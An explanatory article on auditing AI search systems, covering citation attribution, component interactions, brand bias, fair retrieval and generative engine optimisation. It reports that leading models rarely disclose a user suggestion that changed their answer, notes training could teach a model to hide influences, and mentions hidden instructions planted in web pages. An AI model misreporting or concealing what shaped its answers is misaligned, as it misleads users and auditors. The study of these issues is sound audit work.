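In one small model answering short factual questions, the decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. This suggests that the process that attaches a citation can run alongside the one that produces the answer. The finding may not apply to long answers from current products.

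Their argument is right about a single finished answer. Auditors can learn more by changing the input, as in the tests with edited and missing pages, but those tests can't show which source a model used when a page agrees with the model's memory.

### Can a model say what it relied on?

It would be much cheaper to ask the model. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested this on 11 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models answered trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions after a user had suggested an answer. They had to end with a line naming any information that their answer depended on. The table shows how often some of them named the user's suggestion:

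| Model | When it had changed the answer | When it had not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% |

Most of the leading models rarely disclosed a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini usually did, but it also usually disclosed suggestions that had made no difference.

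The last row shows the effect of a training method called CREDIT. The researchers collected a model's answers and used the removal test to find which information had influenced them. They corrected only the final line of each answer to match the test results, then trained the model on the corrected answers. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.79. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, so guessing would score 0.50. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning didn't work as well, because the acknowledgment didn't carry over to the final answer.

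For search, the results on retrieved text matter more than those on user suggestions. The same model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 with passages that argued for a wrong answer, and from 0.64 to 0.75 when two pieces of information conflicted. The study didn't test the leading models on retrieved passages, so their low scores don't show how accurate their web citations are.

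Zhou and colleagues warn that influence on the output is not the same as internal reliance. A page that strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential, even if the model used it. Similarly, if the manufacturer's page and the university's page both supply the answer, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so a model that was perfect by this standard would report relying on neither. The researchers advise using these reports alongside tests that rerun the model, at least where mistakes have serious consequences. They also note that the same data could train a model to hide what influenced it.

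### Which tests work on closed products?

Most of these tests require control of the context, which the user of a search product doesn't have:

| Test | Consumer product | Closed model through an API | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what the model relied on | yes | yes | yes |
| Removing or editing a page | only the auditor's own pages | yes, if the auditor supplies the pages | yes |
| Shapley values from repeated answers | no | yes, for a few pages | yes |
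| ContextCite | no | only if the API gives the probability of a chosen answer | yes |
| Copying internal values | no | no | yes |

With a closed model, the most practical approach is to switch off its own search and supply saved pages through the API, as Hagar did to test how memories affect citations. The auditor can then remove or edit pages. Abbas and colleagues write that closed frontier models don't expose the probabilities that ContextCite and similar methods need. An auditor can estimate them by generating answers repeatedly and counting how often an answer recurs. Using 25 answers for each of 32 reduced contexts requires 800 answers per question. Results from this setup may not hold for the company's search product.

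In a live product, an auditor can change only pages they control. A university could alter a harmless detail on its own website, wait until the search engine has updated its copy, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, and similar answers that don't depend on the page stay the same, the page probably had an effect. If it doesn't, the system may have used memory, another page or an old copy.

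The UK's new opt-out from Google's generated answers could also make removal tests possible. Once it covers individual pages, which is due by March 2027, a publisher could withdraw a random half of its pages and compare the answers for that half with those for the rest. Google would probably retrieve other pages instead, so the test would measure what the answers lose without the publisher's pages, not how much the generator relied on a page it had retrieved.

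## When an answer is biased or wrong, which component is responsible?

In November 2026, Google changed its generator and its ranking systems within days of each other. Suppose that after a change like this, small news outlets receive a much lower share of citations than before. An engineer who still has the old components can rerun the same questions with every combination:

| | Old generator | New generator |
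|---|---|---|
| Old retriever | 40% | 37% |
| New retriever | 38% | 15% |

An audit of the new retriever alone would find a fall of two points, and an audit of the new generator alone would find a fall of three. Either could pass for noise. If the two effects simply added up, the share would be 35%, but it is 15%. The other 20 points of the 25-point fall are the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both components are new:

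I = 15 − 38 − 37 + 40 = −20

This could happen if the new retriever finds nearly as many small outlets as the old one but ranks them at the bottom. The old generator draws on the whole list, so the order hardly matters. The new generator draws mainly on the first few pages listed, which does no harm with the old retriever as long as that retriever ranks small outlets near the top.

It makes little sense to ask which component caused most of the 25-point fall, because the answer depends on the order in which they were replaced. If the company had replaced the retriever first, the generator would seem to account for 23 points. If it had replaced the generator first, the retriever would seem to account for 22. Shapley values would assign 12 points to the retriever and 13 to the generator, which hides that restoring either old component would recover nearly all of the loss.

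Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring the effect of one component, because the calculation uses four averages instead of two. With 400 independent answers per combination and a standard deviation of 30 points between answers, the margin of error is about ±4 points for one component's effect and ±6 for the interaction.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed in theory that classifiers that are fair in isolation can form an unfair system, and that seemingly unfair ones can form a fair system. Experiments on RAG have since found that components also interact in practice. In *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025), a fairness filter cut a measure of unfairness from 0.431 to 0.060 when a small Llama model wrote the answers. With the same filter and retriever but Mistral 7B writing the answers, the measure rose slightly, from 0.356 to 0.367. Testing the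 filter with only one of these models would therefore have been misleading about its effect with the other.

### Four ways to locate a fault

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Search on and search off | the question and the model | the effects of query writing, retrieval, selection and a longer context |
| Different generators, same documents | the evidence | what a model remembers from how it uses the documents |
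| Different retrievers, same generator | the model and its instructions | which pages the retriever found from their number, length and order |
| One feature of a document changed | everything else in the context | the feature's effect on the answer from its effect in a live search, where the page might never be retrieved |

Switching search on and off is the most widely available test because many closed products allow it. It is also the least specific, since it changes everything from the first query to the length of the context. If search is optional for the system, switching it on may not trigger a search.

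Giving different generators the same documents removes differences in retrieval, but it also removes the queries that each model would have written for itself. Changing the retriever while keeping one generator shows the retriever's effect with that generator only. To measure how the retriever and generator interact, the auditor has to test every retriever with every generator. Outsiders can do this with open models, but a company is unlikely to let them swap the parts of its product.

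### Do popular brands enter through memory or search?

Monaco and colleagues audited answers to Italian shopping questions to find out whether retrieval reduces a model's preference for famous brands. They collected 19,200 answers, half with search on and half with search off, and analyzed 1,176 brands in insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty.

With search on, the most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the engine. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with search on. The researchers conclude that retrieval does not reduce a bias already in parametric memory.

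The averages hide some large effects, however. In four of the 12 combinations of engine and sector, search significantly changed the advantage of a tenfold increase in popularity:

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, GPT-5.5 | 0.71 | 1.52 |
| Insurance, Perplexity Sonar | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Travel, GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Sport, Perplexity Sonar | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Search more than doubled the advantage of popular insurers on GPT-5.5. On Sonar, popular insurers had an advantage only with search, because Sonar hardly ever named an insurer without it. Even when the advantage is the same with and without search, the causes may differ, because search could weaken the influence of the model's memory while adding pages that favour popular brands.

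The result for Gemini is harder to interpret because Gemini often didn't search even when it could. The popularity advantage was 0.95 when it searched and 1.34 with search off. But Gemini itself determined which questions it searched for, so the difference could come from the questions rather than from searching.

Memory can also influence retrieval, as when GPT-5.5 put popular travel brands into its first query, before it had seen any page. If the retriever then returns pages about famous brands, it may be working correctly, and the bias may come from the generator. But memory isn't the whole explanation. Over a third of the brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned appeared only in later queries, which the model could have based on pages it had found. Answers with similar queries also tended to name similar brands, even when the researchers removed brand names from the queries before comparing them.

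In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum fitted a model of these stages to 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models, collected between June and September 2026. Each answer came from a question that didn't name the brand being tracked. The table shows how often the answer did:

| | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Brand's website not cited, name not in any query | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Website cited only | 49.0% | 58.4% |
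| Name in a query only | 64.4% | 84.8% |
| Both | 91.4% | 100% |

For GPT, the interaction is 91.4 − 49.0 − 64.4 + 2.8 = −19 points, almost the same as in the example of the small outlets. But here it has a trivial cause. Adding the two effects would give a rate of 111%, which is impossible. When rates come close to 0% or 100%, an auditor should therefore check the interaction on the log-odds scale, which has no such limits. The fitted model uses that scale:

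log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βH + γE + δF + θX

P is the probability that the answer names the brand. H is the log odds of a mention, estimated from earlier runs of the same question. E is 1 if the answer cites the brand's website, F is 1 if a query contains the brand's name, and X describes the type of question. The Greek letters are weights that Tannenbaum estimated separately for GPT and Gemini.

The model gave a higher probability to a later answer that named the brand than to one that didn't 96% of the time for GPT and 94% for Gemini. Using past mentions alone gave 94% and 92%, so most of the predictive power comes from the tendency of brands named before to be named again.

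The model is much less informative about causes. When the same question was repeated, the brand appeared more often in runs that cited its website, by 40 points on GPT and 49 on Gemini. Differences between brands or questions can't explain this gap, but a system might cite a company's website because it was already going to name the company. H also doesn't measure parametric memory, because the earlier runs could search too. Tannenbaum, whose company sells software for this kind of measurement, describes the equation as predictive, not causal.

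Answers without citations are somewhat better evidence of the model's memory, though the model could have retrieved pages without citing them. In 40 such answers from a smaller test, two established competitors appeared 30 and 28 times, while the tracked brand never appeared.

### The same page under a different name

Popular brands may get more mentions because they sell better products or publish more useful pages. To hold the content constant, Monaco and colleagues took five real product pages for each of 24 questions and had four models rank them with search off. They chose one page near the middle of the ranking and replaced all its brand and product names, leaving every other word the same. They also varied the order of the pages and the writing style, for a total of 48,000 rankings.

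| Change to the page | Places gained out of five |
|---|---|
| From an invented brand and product to the true ones | 0.44 |
| From an invented product name to the true one, under the true brand | 0.14 |
| From an invented brand to a less popular real one | 0.19 |
| From a less popular real brand to a more popular one | 0.05 (not significant) |

For comparison, showing the page first instead of last moved it up 0.27 places. The models evidently favoured real names over invented ones, but popularity made no clear difference between two real brands. This suggests that much of the popularity bias in the deployed engines arises before the final comparison of pages, perhaps when the model writes its queries. A modest effect at the last stage is still possible, because the confidence interval for the more popular brand extends to 0.22 places.

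A page's other content can also reveal its brand. When the researchers replaced the names on the page and asked the models to guess the brand, the models were right 38% of the time. The advantage of the true brand over the invented one was unrelated to how often the models recognised the page, so recognition probably doesn't explain it. But the effect of the product name came mostly from recognisable pages.

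Ranking an unknown company lower can also be reasonable, since a buyer might worry about returns or whether the firm exists. With search on, the model could look for reviews. Monaco and colleagues propose testing real companies founded after a model's training ended, which would show whether search lets a newcomer catch up.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports a much more extreme result. It tested a model on ten skincare products that differed only in name, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The model recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, where an even choice would have produced about 67. The paper concludes that the model ignored the products' specifications, but the test can't show this because the specifications were identical. A model that used brand names only to break ties would also have chosen the real brand every time. To measure the strength of the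 preference, researchers would have to gradually improve an invented brand's product until the model switched to it.

### Does fairer retrieval lead to fairer answers?

A retriever normally returns pages in the same order every time, so a page in sixth place may never reach a generator that receives only five, even if it's as useful as the first. In *Towards Fair RAG*, Kim and Diaz (2024) tested whether shuffling the ranking would make the generator use sources more equally. They combined three retrievers with four generators, sampled 100 rankings for each question, and varied how strongly the shuffling favoured high-scoring pages.

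Fairer rankings generally led to more equal use of the sources, but the generator could undo some of the gain by relying mostly on the few most useful pages. On the two tasks reported in detail, slightly shuffling the rankings significantly improved the answers in three of 24 comparisons and made none significantly worse. Nearly random rankings made them significantly worse in 21 of 24. Kim and Diaz counted a page as used if it supported the answer, which doesn't prove that the page influenced it.

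It is harder to use retrieval to make an answer treat people or views fairly. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked for examples of famous people and scored the results from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women). Llama 8B scored −0.52 without retrieval, and the retriever's top-ranked pages scored −0.25. Together they scored −0.62, further towards men than either alone. On political questions, where −1 means all liberal, the same model scored −0.85, the retriever scored −0.43, and the two together scored −0.50.

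The researchers then retrained the retriever to create versions with different biases and connected them to six generators. For each generator, the bias of the system followed roughly a straight line:

R = sE + L + ε

The bias of the whole system can be modelled as R = sE + L + ε, where E is the retriever's bias, L is the generator's bias without retrieval, s is how strongly the generator responds to the retriever's bias, and ε is the remaining error. Ignoring ε, a balanced answer requires E = −L/s. If L is −0.5 and s is 0.8, the retriever has to favour women by 0.63. A neutral retriever would leave the answers at −0.5. If s is only 0.4, the retriever would need a bias of 1.25, which is outside the scale, so no retriever could balance the system.

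A difference in s between two generators is an interaction. In the example of the small outlets, the same change of retriever lowered their share by two points with the old generator and by 22 with the new one, so the new generator was 11 times as sensitive. Kim and colleagues found that generators were more sensitive on gender than on politics. Their systems retrieved only one page per question, so the values of s may not hold for products that use ten. Balancing the answer in this way also means that readers who open the citations would find a slanted selection of pages.

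A correction that works for one topic can also make another worse. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a system questions with two correct candidates, a man and a woman, and counted how often it chose only one of them. The retriever was better at finding the woman's article on eight of nine topics, yet the system favoured men on four topics. For example, it favoured men on questions about actors and filmmakers, and women on questions about human rights. Averaged over all topics, the gender bias was almost exactly zero, although on the typical topic it was nearly two points from zero.

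| | Average gap per topic, ignoring direction |
|---|---|
| Original system | 1.69 points |
| Equal numbers of documents about men and women | 1.93 points |
| One retrained reranker for all topics | 1.75 points |
| A separate reranker for each topic | 0.83 points |

Balancing the documents did lower the gap on a second dataset, from 1.56 to 1.12 points. The separate rerankers worked better on both datasets, probably because Park and colleagues trained them on the generator's replies instead of the gender of the people in the documents. These gaps are small, but their opposite directions matter to an auditor because a single score would have shown almost no bias.

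Retrieval can also help some questions more than others. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) had two models write short Wikipedia articles from their titles, and titles from the articles. They tested the models with three retrievers and without retrieval. Retrieval brought the text closer to the original on average, but it often widened the gap between groups of subjects, such as popular and obscure places. For geography articles grouped by popularity, the gap for Google's Gemma model grew from 8.3 points without retrieval to 20.8 with one of the retrievers.

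For some combinations, retrieval usually narrowed the gap, although Dehghan and McDonald describe such cases as exceptions. When Gemma wrote titles for the geography articles, retrieval narrowed the gap in 10 of 12 comparisons. An auditor who tested only one task could have concluded either that retrieval usually narrows the gap or that it rarely does, depending on the task.

### Pages written for generative search

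Publishers now edit pages to make generated answers more likely to cite them or name their products, a practice known as generative engine optimisation (GEO). *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies, points out that a helpful rewrite and a hidden instruction to the model both work by changing the text the system reads. It proposes judging such changes by whether they are truthful, preserve the meaning, disclose what they should and contain no hidden instructions. These criteria are more useful than the publisher's motive, because nearly every publisher wants attention.

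Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting pages without changing the facts barely moved them, but adding claims can have more effect. In *GroundedGEO*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of detail to one of five product descriptions for each of 50 shopping queries. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B ranked the products, relevant claims without evidence raised the edited product by about 0.26 to 0.37 places. Additions of the same length that had evidence, or were irrelevant to the query, had no significant effect. The gain was marginal on a second model and absent on a third.

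The model saw only the descriptions, so a lack of evidence can't be why it preferred some claims. More likely, it preferred them because someone inventing claims can match the buyer's request exactly, while an honest seller is limited to what the product does. Xia and colleagues also point out that no ranker can distinguish a true claim from an identical false one without evidence from outside the description.

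One remedy is to lower a product's score for each relevant claim that the supplied evidence doesn't support. With correct labels, this reduced how often descriptions with unsupported claims reached the top three from 65% to 43%. But every automatic judge tested failed the reliability standard set in advance. The method also ranked honest descriptions lower when the evidence for their claims was removed, which could be a serious problem for a new company with few reviews.

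### Is it bias or different content?

A small publisher may get few citations for reasons unrelated to its size. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists several, including broken page code, important text that the system cuts off, and a page that answers a slightly different question. An auditor should check for these before alleging bias, although a system that regularly fails to read small publishers' pages still puts those publishers at a disadvantage.

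Comparing cited and uncited pages across the web can also be misleading. Large publishers may be more likely to have both clear headings and a well-known name, so headings can appear to attract citations when the name is responsible. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) addresses this by comparing pages within the same website, using 90 days of answers from two markets. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched users' questions received more citations, but commonly recommended GEO practices made no apparent difference. The engine's retrieval explained much more of the variation in citations than the pages' features did. Every page ChatGPT cited came from its search results, which were ordered differently from Google's or Bing's.

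Experiments can separate these causes more clearly. *What Gets Cited* (2026) reports 252,000 trials on six models. Each trial used two sources that differed in one feature of their content. The researchers hid the brands and swapped the order of the sources, so neither brand nor order could explain the result.

To separate the effect of a name from that of the text, an auditor can swap the names on two real pages. Suppose that a famous weedkiller brand and a small one each have a page in the context, and the answers cite them at these rates:

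| | Famous name | Small name |
|---|---|---|
| Famous brand's text | 60% | 50% |
| Small brand's text | 38% | 30% |

The original gap is 30 percentage points (60% versus 30%). The name accounts for eight to ten of those points, depending on which text it appears with, and the text accounts for the other 20 to 22. The auditor would still have to judge whether the famous brand's text justifies its advantage. Preferring that text is reasonable if it gives the drying time and the small brand's page doesn't, but harder to defend if it only sounds more confident.

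This test applies only when both pages are already in the context. If the live system retrieves the famous brand's page for 90% of questions and the small brand's page for 20%, retrieval probably matters more than the name or the text.
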